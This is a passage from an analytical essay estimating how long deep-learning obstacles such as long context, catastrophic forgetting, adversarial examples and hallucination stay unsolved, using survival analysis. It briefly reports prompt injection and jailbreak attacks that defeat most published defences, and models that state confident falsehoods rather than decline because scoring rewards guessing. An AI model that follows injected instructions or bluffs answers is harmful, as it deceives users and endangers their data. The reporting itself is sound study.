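Cost is probably one reason for the halt. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a question that fills the window costs $8 for the input alone, though the price drops when the model has recently read the same text. Developers have also found a way around the limit. OpenAI's coding tool used to summarise the session whenever the window filled, and each summary could leave out why a fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, the tool can keep notes and search earlier windows. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5's own notes help it stay focused over millions of tokens.

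The usefulness of a model's notes depends on how well it judges what to write down. In November 2026 the testing company Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 struggled with memory while running a simulated vending business, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The model also suspected that the exercise was a test, so memory may not have been its main difficulty.

### Finding one fact

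When Anthropic announced the 100,000-token window, it changed one line of *The Great Gatsby* and asked Claude what was different. Claude found the change in 22 seconds. Two months later, in July 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues published *Lost in the Middle*, which showed that models could miss information in much shorter inputs. They gave models a question and 20 short passages, about 4,000 tokens in total, and varied the position of the one passage that contained the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76% of the questions correctly when that passage came first, 54% when it came tenth and 63% when it came last. It got 56% with no passages at all, slightly better than when the answer was in the tenth passage.

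Part of the difficulty lies in softmax, which divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens. More attention for one token therefore means less for the others, as Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind has pointed out, according to The Decoder. Suppose the right token scores 10 and every other token scores 0. Among 2,048 tokens, the right one gets 91% of the attention. Among a million, it gets 2%, and its score would have to rise to about 16 to get 91% again. A model can learn to produce such scores, but it needs training on long inputs. Dwarkesh Patel quotes Amodei in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* as saying that models may do worse when a company serves them at longer lengths than it trained them on.

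Finding a plainly worded fact in a long input soon became easy for models. The usual test, which Greg Kamradt popularised in November 2023, hides an out-of-place sentence in a long text and asks about it. Claude 2.1 scored 27% on Anthropic's version, and 98% after Anthropic began the model's answer for it with a few words about the most relevant sentence. The model had mostly been finding the sentence but tended not to use it in its answer. In February 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the hidden text 99% of the time in inputs of up to a million tokens. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found that by 2025 Gemini 2.5 Flash no longer did worse on facts in the middle of the input, at least for simple factual questions, even when the input nearly filled the context window.

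These tests let a model succeed by matching words. NoLiMa, which Ali Modarressi and colleagues published in February 2025, removes the overlap in wording between the question and the sentence that answers it. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Of 12 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, ten scored less than half as well on 32,000-token texts as on short ones. GPT-4o, one of the best, dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%.

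Another way to make the search harder is to add decoys. In MRCR, a long artificial conversation contains several almost identical requests, and the model has to reproduce, for example, the second poem about tapirs, as LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* explains. The hardest common version has eight lookalikes. These are the scores on OpenAI's version for inputs of between 512,000 and about a million tokens:

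| Model | Score with eight lookalikes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 96.3% |

The first two scores come from CodingFleet, a blog, and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the challenges of long context. Most of the gap closed within months, as with the Winograd schemas.

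Other companies' results are less even. Google uses its own version of the test, so its scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's, but they show that length still mattered a lot in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports scores for that model of 91.8% at 128,000 tokens and 54.0% at a million. A month later, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reported 97.0% for the next version at 128,000 tokens. Scores can also fall from one version to the next. CodingFleet lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% on OpenAI's test and its successor, Opus 4.7, at 32.2%, though the two may not have been tested under the same conditions.

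### Using many parts at once

RULER, which Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia published in April 2024, was an early test of more than whether a model can find a piece of information in a long input. It has 13 tasks, with inputs of adjustable length. Some are searches with decoys. In another, statements such as "X1 = 12345" and "X2 = X1" are scattered through the text, and the model has to list every variable that equals 12345. In a third, it has to name the most common words, so it can't skip any of the text. GPT-4's score fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000. Hsieh and colleagues counted a length as usable if a model scored above 85.6%, which was the score of a small, older model at 4,000 tokens. By that standard, GPT-4 could use 64,000 tokens, half its advertised window, and only about half the models tested could use 32,000.

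Stories are closer to what people want models to read. Fiction.Live tests how well a model follows an intricate plot. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 did about as well on it as Gemini 2.5 Pro for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. At 192,000 tokens, which was still within o3's advertised limit of 200,000, o3's score fell sharply while Gemini's stayed above 90%.

The clearest recent evidence comes from GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. Each input contains a long list of links between items with meaningless names. For some questions, the model has to list the items that link directly to a given item, which only requires finding the right lines. For others, it has to list the items that are a certain number of links away, so it must find some lines, use them to work out which lines to look for next, and repeat. A model scores 100 if it lists every right item and no wrong ones.

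Agentpedia gives these scores from a document that Anthropic published in June 2026:

| Task and input length | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links, 1 million tokens | 83.3 | 97.5 |
| Chains of links, 256,000 tokens | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| Chains of links, 1 million tokens | 68.1 | 79.4 |

On GraphWalks at a million tokens, Mythos 5 was nearly perfect at finding direct links but scored 18 points lower at following chains of them. Small errors add up in a chain, so a model that gets each link right 97.5% of the time gets nine in a row right only about 80% of the time. Real tasks may involve shorter chains than these, or much longer ones.

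GraphWalks is also artificial in a way that makes models look worse than they are in use, because a model that can run code could write a short program to follow the links without mistakes. A program would also help the lawyer if every approval used the same wording, but not if one director wrote "fine by me" in reply to a message about three different payments. The model would then have to read and interpret the emails itself.

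### Seven months or nearly seven years

| Obstacle and standard | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length vector, leading translation systems | First reports (September 2014) | Google Translate adopts attention (September 2016) | 2 years |
| Accepting a million tokens | Cost of long inputs described (June 2017) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | 6 years 8 months |
| Finding a plainly worded fact | *Lost in the Middle* (July 2023) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | 7 months |
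| Finding one of eight lookalikes in a million tokens | OpenAI's MRCR (April 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 1 year 5 months |
| Reasoning over many parts | RULER (April 2024) | Still open (June 2026) | At least 2 years 2 months |

The figure for accepting long inputs drops to three years and nine months if the count starts with GPT-3, when a longer window would already have been useful. The figure for lookalikes depends on one model and its maker's own test, so a stricter forecaster would wait for a second company to match the result. For reasoning, Mythos 5's scores are the latest evidence considered here that the problem was still unsolved, and later models may have done better.

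The durations are short partly because the obstacles appeared one after another. Nobody could test whether a model could find one fact in a million tokens until a model could accept a million tokens, so the time counted for solving that obstacle starts late, when the methods and money already existed. Someone who asked in 2017 when AI would be able to work with a whole archive would have had to wait for each of these obstacles to be solved in turn, and nine years later it still wasn't clear that AI could do this.

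Some researchers hope that a long enough window could replace continual learning, for instance by holding a record of an employee's first six months on the job. This would work only if the model could also connect what happened in the first week with what happened in the twentieth, so a forecast that relies on it depends on progress in reasoning over long inputs, not only on reading them.

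## Obstacles that are still open

Most of the cases so far have an end date, at least for a narrow version of the problem. Leaving out unsolved obstacles would make the typical wait look too short. Suppose researchers named ten obstacles in 2006, solved six of them after 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 years, and had still not solved the other four in 2026. The six solved obstacles took four years on average. Counting the other four at the 20 years they have lasted so far raises the average to 10.4 years, and it will keep rising until somebody solves them.

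Three of the best-known open obstacles are catastrophic forgetting, adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a network fail) and hallucination (a language model stating something false as if it were fact). They are well known partly because they have lasted so long, so a sample of only these three would overstate how long obstacles usually take to solve.

| Obstacle | First clear description | Latest evidence that it was open | Minimum duration |
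|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1989 | October 2026 | 37 years |
| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | December 2025 | 12 years |
| Hallucination | 2018 | November 2025 | 7 years |

### Why networks forget

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving one, such as 1 + 4 and 7 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums involving two. After a single round of the new training, it could no longer answer the old sums properly. It even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

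The same thing happens in a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose task A is to output 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1, which the network does when both weights are 1. Task B is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only w₁ affects that output, so training on B raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now outputs 4 on task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both tasks right, but training on a new task does nothing to preserve the old one, as *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains.

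Training on both tasks together would have found the right weights. That remedy is replay, one of three families of methods described in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. Another adds new units for new skills. The third limits how far the important weights can move, and its best-known example is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

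L = L_B + (λ/2) × sum of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight network, if L_B is half the squared error and λF is 1 for each weight, w₁ stops at 2. The network is then wrong by 1 on both tasks, having half forgotten A and half learned B. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma. It is less severe in a large network, which has many weights that hardly affect the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues got one network to learn a series of Atari games with much less forgetting than usual, though it didn't play them as well as a separate network for each game would have.

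It isn't clear whether larger models forget less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that forgetting decreases as models get more weights, and that it is far less than earlier studies suggested. But Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. The paper's result covers the ordinary stages of training before release, when a developer makes a few large updates, whereas learning from use would require a great many small ones.

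Models trained on examples start to lose general abilities after some hundreds of these small updates, according to Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, a company that trains and hosts AI models for other businesses. O'Neill was one of three researchers whom Patel (2026) interviewed in September in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, and *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the discussion, reports his remark. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so the model keeps more of what it knew but also takes in little new knowledge. Models thousands of times larger than those of 2017 still face the same trade-off between keeping old knowledge and learning new things.

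Self-distillation fine-tuning, from January 2026, is an attempt to get around it. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues show a model a worked example in its prompt and let it answer with that help. They then train the same model to give that kind of answer without the example. Because the model learns from its own wording, its weights should need to change less. In their experiments, one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. But that is a much easier test than the hundreds of updates in O'Neill's complaint, which also covered on-policy distillation, the family of methods this one belongs to.

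A network that trains for long enough on changing tasks can also stop learning new ones. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that a model eventually saturates if its developers keep training it, which is why they train a new one. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more hopeful. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units. Sutton has a commercial interest in this view, since he has just co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

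Continual learning has had success on narrow tasks. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested it on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, where the prediction model had to handle 25 product configurations as they entered production. Bosch's machines produce too much data to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Baseten (2026) calls continual learning "essentially solved" for specialised tasks with a fixed format, such as summarising documents or extracting data. Baseten sells this kind of training, but the Bosch result gives the claim some support. Baseten doesn't extend the claim to general models, because it thinks remembering gets harder as the range of things to remember grows.

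Perfect memory may also be the wrong standard. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) questions the usual assumption that a learner should keep everything. An employee who forgets how to use software the company has dropped is no worse at the job. If "solved" means that a model never forgets anything, the obstacle could count as open long after it has stopped mattering.

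### Will models learn on the job?

The dispute that matters most to forecasters is about a broader ability, getting better at a job by doing it. In June 2025 Patel described writing an essay with a language model. Its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and improved as it saw Patel's corrections, but the improvement was gone by the next session. The remaining option was to write better instructions, which Patel compared to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next one a page of notes. Patel argued that models that couldn't learn on the job would do many parts of office jobs but couldn't replace the people who hold them, and found it hard to see a solution arriving within a few years.

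Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that he put even odds on a solution by the end of 2028, where Patel had said 2032, because he expected AI to be speeding up the research by then. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that models learn in a fundamentally different way from people. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt thought both were improving.

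Anthropic's leaders were even more optimistic. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, later predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to the publication Transformer.

Google's Nested Learning research, from November 2025, got the most attention. It adds blocks of weights that keep changing while the model is in use, some often and others rarely, so that the slower ones can store new information without overwriting everything. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. When the model learned only from the text in its context window, it lost Manchu once it started Kalamang. With three levels of memory, it was almost as good at each language as if it had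 learned only that one.

That is encouraging, but the largest model built from scratch on this design had only 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design probably just made models "forget a little bit less". It still relied on people to supply neatly prepared data, and nobody had tested whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Small experiments also don't reveal how much it would cost to serve many users. A company can do this cheaply when all users share the same weights, because it can process their requests together. If each user's model has learned different things, the company loses much of that saving.

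*Language Models Need Sleep* (June 2026) develops the idea by adding a sleep phase, in which the model takes in little or no new data and copies what its fast-changing layers have learned into newly added parameters in the slower ones. Tests on new facts, learning from a few examples, long inputs and continual learning supported the method. In late October, with two months of Douglas's year left, two Google researchers behind the method, one of the most discussed, presented it to a wider audience in Google Research's *The sleep framework*. They still described the problem as open, writing that language models "remain largely static" once deployed.

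Composer, a coding model from Cursor, may be the closest product to working continual learning. O'Neill said Cursor tests an updated version every five hours and releases it if it has improved. *AI 2027* had imagined developers adding weekly and then daily rounds of training on real-world work in early 2027, so this one coding model is ahead of that schedule. It also fits Patel's 2025 prediction that a broken early version would come well before a fully working one. But coding gives quick and fairly clear feedback, and O'Neill said the forgetting starts when a developer tries the same loop for a single company or task. The researchers Patel interviewed expected the gap between releases to shrink from months to days and then hours, at which point continual learning would really be solved.

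### Notes instead of new weights

Some people think research on continual learning is unnecessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called continual learning a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts researchers, and argued that scaling up current systems would give the same result without dedicated research. The argument relies on larger context windows and better notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that this combination would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, since newer models use their notes better. It also describes a failure in which Kimi K2.5 always mentioned a stray note about apples, while another model ignored it.

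In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel set out this argument fairly before answering it. Patel's answer has several parts:

- The store of text would keep growing with every user and every month, whereas people compress what they learn, and the compression itself helps them generalise.
- Between 30 and 50% of a leading company's compute goes to serving users, and the model learns nothing from any of it, although this is where it would find out what people actually want and what mistakes it makes.
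- Developers can't rehearse some skills in a simulator. A model can attempt the same coding task a thousand times in parallel, but it can't win the same election or build the same business a thousand times, so it has to learn from very few attempts.

The second point shows that frozen weights are wasteful, but not that notes are inadequate. The third is stronger, though it is really about how much a model learns from each attempt. A model with poor judgement about what an election result meant would write poor notes and make poor weight updates.

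Evidence from use still supports Patel's view, with exceptions. In November 2026 Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". Patel had defined the ability in 2025 with the example of an AI video editor that knows the channel after six months, so the standard hasn't changed. This is only one employer's experience, and Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, points out that the usual benchmarks measure how smart an agent is rather than how much it learns. That makes it hard to tell when the obstacle has gone.

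On the evidence up to 5 December, Douglas's prediction looks wrong. No leading model is known to learn from its users by changing its weights without a separate round of training, and in September Millidge still named continual learning as a possible reason superintelligence might not arrive by 2036. A company could still announce a solution before the year ends, or could already have one it hasn't released. Amodei's remark is harder to score because he gave no date. Notes would count under a generous reading of "satisfying", and they have avoided much of the problem in programming, where most of what matters is written down. The lack of continual learning still limits the leading systems in jobs that depend on an employer's unwritten preferences.

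Part of the delay may be deliberate. IBM's Gabe Goodhart says companies rely on static weights to build trust, since a model that worked yesterday should work today. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that developers now test each new version before they release it. A model that changed after every conversation would soon differ from the one they tested. Developers can therefore hold off on using a technical solution after it exists, and a base rate that measures the time until the leading systems change would include that wait.

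### Small changes that fool a network

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image network mislabel almost any picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Other networks often mislabeled the altered picture too, including some with different layers or different training images. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the output.

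Progress on this obstacle is unusually easy to follow because researchers have kept to one benchmark. It uses the CIFAR-10 images and allows each colour value to change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still labels correctly after a standard set of automated tests has searched for the most harmful change allowed. An ordinary network gets about 95% of unaltered images right and almost none of the altered ones. These are the best scores among networks published by each year:

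| Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 75.3% |

The record rose by 22 points in the first two years and by only nine in the next four. Most of the gains came from combining larger networks and more data with adversarial training, which means training the network on altered images.

Anyone relying on developers' own scores and announcements would have recorded this obstacle as solved several times. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences from one conference. Seven had mainly made the network's weaknesses harder for the usual tests to find. Under better tests, six of these failed completely and the seventh failed partly.

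In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to robust accuracy and predicted that it would level off at about 90%, though reaching that level by scaling alone would take too much compute. They also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the changes make a picture look like something else. A fair standard for "solved" is therefore about 90%, which puts the remaining gap in 2024 at 15 points instead of 25.

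The weakness this benchmark measures hardly limits the leading systems, and few companies would choose an image model by its score. The same weakness matters much more in language models. An attacker can word a request so that a model breaks its rules, or hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read. Simon Willison named the second kind of attack "prompt injection" in September 2022. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences. Most of these were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

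Companies work around this with extra layers of protection. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that separate models screening Claude's inputs and outputs had reduced the success rate of a large set of adversarial test prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Even 4% is a lot for an agent with access to somebody's email. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, would probably never be fully solved. Adversarial inputs therefore limit what a careful user can let a model do unsupervised, though not how hard a problem it can work on. They have been an obstacle for at least 12 years if prompt injection and the image problem are counted as one, while prompt injection alone, counted from 2022, had lasted three years by 2025.

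### Confident false statements

Machine translation researchers were using the word "hallucination" by 2018, when Katherine Lee and colleagues found that adding a single word to a sentence could make a network produce a fluent translation with no connection to it. In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues found unsupported or contradictory details in more than 70% of the one-sentence news summaries they checked. In both cases, the model failed to stick to a text it had been given. With chatbots, the complaint became that models make up facts about the world.

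*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published by Adam Kalai and colleagues in September 2025, gives the best-known explanation of hallucination. Its first half covers training on text. A model can learn facts that follow patterns, like spelling, from many examples, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been through this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, as long as its probabilities are well calibrated. Better networks don't remove this error, because the text doesn't contain enough information to tell the right date from a plausible one.

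The second half explains why later training doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then always better than a blank. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

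p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points.

OpenAI's own figures show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini, the older model, first. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini first, with −4 points per 100 questions to o4-mini's −51.

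This explanation implies that developers could fix hallucination whenever they liked by changing the incentives, which is probably too hopeful. A model can decline at the right times only if it can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and customers may prefer a confident answer to none. Newer models have also sometimes done worse. On OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, o1 hallucinated on 16% of questions, and its successor o3 on 33%. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis published a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53%, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining, so it was wrong on about 41% of all the questions.

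Those tests make models answer from memory, and the main workaround is to use outside sources and checks instead. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that 4.8% of GPT-5's answers contained a major factual error when it used extended reasoning and web search on questions like those of real users, down from 22% for o3. In programming, running the code exposes an invented function within seconds. Checking a legal argument or a medical history takes much longer, which uses up part of the time the model saved. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, told Patel in September 2026 that research still gets held up where models "can't check themselves well enough". His remark covers bad judgement as well as false facts, but it suggests that developers have bypassed hallucination mainly where something other than the model can catch the mistake.

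## Calculating a rate from the cases

The cases so far include ten obstacles with an end date and four that are still open. The table below uses the dates that seemed fairest for each.

| Obstacle | Start | End, or last evidence that it was open | Standard for "solved" | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a plainly worded fact in a long input | July 2023 | February 2024 | One leading model does it at a million tokens | 0.6 |
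| Finding one of eight lookalikes | April 2025 | September 2026 | One leading model does it, on its maker's test | 1.4 |
| Fixed-length vector in translation | September 2014 | September 2016 | Google Translate adopts attention | 2.0 |
| Too little text | July 2022 | September 2024 | Reinforcement learning bypasses it | 2.2 |
| Loss spikes | May 2022 | July 2025 | One trillion-weight run has no spike | 3.2 |
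| Montezuma's Revenge | February 2015 | October 2018 | Mean score above the average human's | 3.7 |
| Accepting a million tokens | June 2017 | February 2024 | One leading model does it | 6.7 |
| Winograd pronouns | 2012 | June 2019 | 89% on one version of the test | 7.0 |
| Too few labels | 2009 | 2018 | Training on plain text bypasses it | 9.0 |
| Vanishing gradients | 1991 | 2015 | Depth no longer limits the leading image systems | 24.0 |
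| Reasoning over many parts of a long input | April 2024 | June 2026 (open) | Leading models do it reliably | At least 2.2 |
| Hallucination | 2018 | November 2025 (open) | Models rarely state falsehoods as fact | At least 7.0 |
| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | December 2025 (open) | Small changes to an input rarely cause failures | At least 12.0 |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1989 | October 2026 (open) | Networks keep learning without losing old skills | At least 37.0 |

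The median time for the ten solved cases is about three and a half years. The mean is six years because vanishing gradients took so long. Both figures exclude the last four rows, which include two of the three longest waits in the table.

### What to do with the open cases

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some of the patients still alive. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) calls these cases right-censored, because the true time is unknown but longer than the time observed. A case can also be censored because the researchers lose touch with the patient. Hallucination is a bit like that, because its count stops in November 2025, where the evidence ends, and nobody had solved it by then.

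Leaving out censored cases can distort an estimate even when the sample is very large. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. Among the companies that had disappeared by 2009, half seemed to last less than about seven years. But 6,873 companies still existed. Including them lowered the estimated rate of disappearance from 9.9% to 5.8% a year, and Daepp and colleagues concluded that the half-life was about a decade.

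### The survival curve by hand

A survival curve, S(t), gives the share of obstacles still open t years after somebody identified them. It starts at 100% and drops whenever an obstacle is solved. The usual way to estimate it from censored data is the Kaplan–Meier method:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The formula has one factor for each duration, up to t years, at which a solution occurred. In each factor, n is the number of obstacles known to be still open just before that point, and d is the number solved at that point. For the 14 cases, the calculation goes like this:

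| Years since identified | Still open and observed (n) | Solved (d) | Factor | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 93% |
| 1.4 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 86% |
| 2.0 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 79% |
| 2.2 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 71% |
| 3.2 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 63% |
| 3.7 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 56% |
| 6.7 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 48% |
| 7.0 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 40% |
| 9.0 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 30% |
| 24.0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 15% |

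Between 2.2 and 3.2 years, n falls by two. One of the two is the text shortage, which reinforcement learning bypassed at 2.2 years. The other is reasoning over long inputs, which had been open for 2.2 years when the evidence ran out. It counts as open in the first four factors and then drops out of the calculation without lowering the curve. (When a solution and a censored case have the same duration, the convention is to treat the censored one as still open at that point.)

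The Kaplan–Meier median is 6.7 years, when the curve first falls below 50%. It is almost twice the median of the solved cases alone because it also includes the four open cases.

The right-hand end of the curve is much less reliable. After 12 years only vanishing gradients and catastrophic forgetting are left, so the drop from 30% to 15% depends on a single thesis from 1991 and a choice of end date. Clark and colleagues suggest cutting a curve off before this point, which here would mean stopping at about ten years.

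### A constant rate

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance that an obstacle still open now will be solved in the next year. The simplest assumption is that it stays the same however long the obstacle has stood. The survival curve is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

and the best estimate of the rate is

λ = number solved / total years observed

The total includes the years that unsolved obstacles have lasted so far. Engineers customarily estimate a machine's mean time between failures in the same way, dividing the total time on test by the number of failures, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). *Minimum Message Length Inference of the Exponential Distribution with Type I Censoring* shows that this estimate of the mean makes the observed data most probable.

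The ten invented obstacles from 2006 had been open for a combined 104 years, and researchers had solved six of them. Dividing 104 by ten gives 10.4 years, which is only a minimum for the average time to a solution. Dividing by six gives an estimated average of 17.3 years, which allows for the further time the other four will remain unsolved.

For the real cases, the solved obstacles lasted 59.8 years in total and the open ones have lasted 58.2 so far, which makes 118 years:

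λ = 10/118 ≈ 0.085 a year

average duration = 118/10 = 11.8 years

half-life = 0.693/λ ≈ 8.2 years

(0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.) Ten solutions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard method, which *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* applies to relapses of neurological diseases, gives a 95% range for the half-life of roughly 4 to 17 years. Even that range depends on two false assumptions, that the 14 cases are a random sample and that they are independent of each other.

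The rate also seems to fall the longer an obstacle stays open. In the first four years after they were identified, the obstacles were open for a combined 43.3 years and six were solved, or about 14% a year. After the fourth year, they were open for a combined 74.7 years and four were solved, or about 5% a year. This is probably because the easy obstacles are solved first, though the pattern also fits Lindy's law, under which the expected further wait grows with the time already waited. With so few cases, it could also be chance.

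So a half-life of 8.2 years is probably too long for a new obstacle and too short for one that has already lasted a decade. The constant rate gives a new obstacle a 35% chance of being solved within five years, while the Kaplan–Meier curve gives 44%.

### How far the answer moves

Most of the dates in the table are debatable. The most important is the year the vanishing gradient problem was solved, which could be 1997, when LSTM appeared, instead of 2015. Using 1997 would shorten this case, the longest of the solved ones, from 24 years to 6.

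| Version of the list | Median of solved cases | Kaplan–Meier median | Half-life at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 cases | 3.5 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Vanishing gradients end in 1997 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Vanishing gradients count as three obstacles | 3.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Bypassed cases are censored, not solved | 3.5 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| Exploration and common sense replace the game and the pronoun test | 2.7 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
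| One case each for training data and long inputs | 5.2 | 7.0 | 11.9 |

Changing the end date to 1997 doesn't affect the median of the solved cases, because six years is still in the upper half of the list. The mean of the solved cases falls from 6.0 years to 4.2, the Kaplan–Meier median falls by about eight months, and the half-life falls by more than a year. The half-life is more sensitive than the Kaplan–Meier median because it is calculated from a constant rate, which uses every year of every case. Catastrophic forgetting accounts for 37 of the 118 years, and without it the half-life would be 5.6 years.

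The fifth row of results counts exploration and common sense instead of Montezuma's Revenge and the Winograd schemas, which were supposed to represent them. Both wider problems had been open for at least ten years at the date of the latest evidence, so two successes become two failures. The median time for solved cases still falls from 3.5 years to 2.7, because the two cases removed took longer than most of the others. A forecaster who looks only at solved cases can therefore become more optimistic even though fewer problems were solved.

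The last row reduces the list to nine obstacles by keeping only the text shortage from the data cases and only "accepting a million tokens" from the long-input cases. This removes three obstacles that were solved quickly, one that took longer and one that is still unsolved, and raises the half-life to about 12 years.

Reasonable choices give half-lives between 7 and 12 years, and the small sample would allow an even wider range. Neither nine nor fourteen hand-picked cases can establish a rate for deep learning, but they illustrate the method and show how much an estimate depends on decisions that a forecaster can easily make without noticing.

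### Missing and overlapping cases

The Kaplan–Meier method corrects for listed obstacles that are still open, but not for obstacles missing from the list because one team fixed them too quickly for anyone to name them or because everyone quietly gave up on them.

Omissions from the list could change the half-life a lot. If the list is missing six problems that researchers solved in six months each, adding them lowers the half-life from 8.2 years to 5.2. If it is instead missing three forgotten problems that have each been open for 20 years, adding them raises the half-life to 12.3 years. Both kinds of omission are likely, and the table doesn't show how many there are of each.

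Recent cases can also bias the rate because, as with benchmarks, any that are already solved must have been solved quickly. Treating unsolved cases as censored corrects for this only if the table includes the recent failures too. Four of the five obstacles in the table that date from 2020 or later are solved, which gives a rate of about 42% a year. But the table counts prompt injection under adversarial examples and models' failure to learn on the job under forgetting, both of which are older obstacles. Listing these two newer problems separately as recent open cases lowers the rate to 28% a year. That is still far above the 5.5% for obstacles identified before 2020, so progress may have become faster, but the table could be missing an unknown number of other recent failures.

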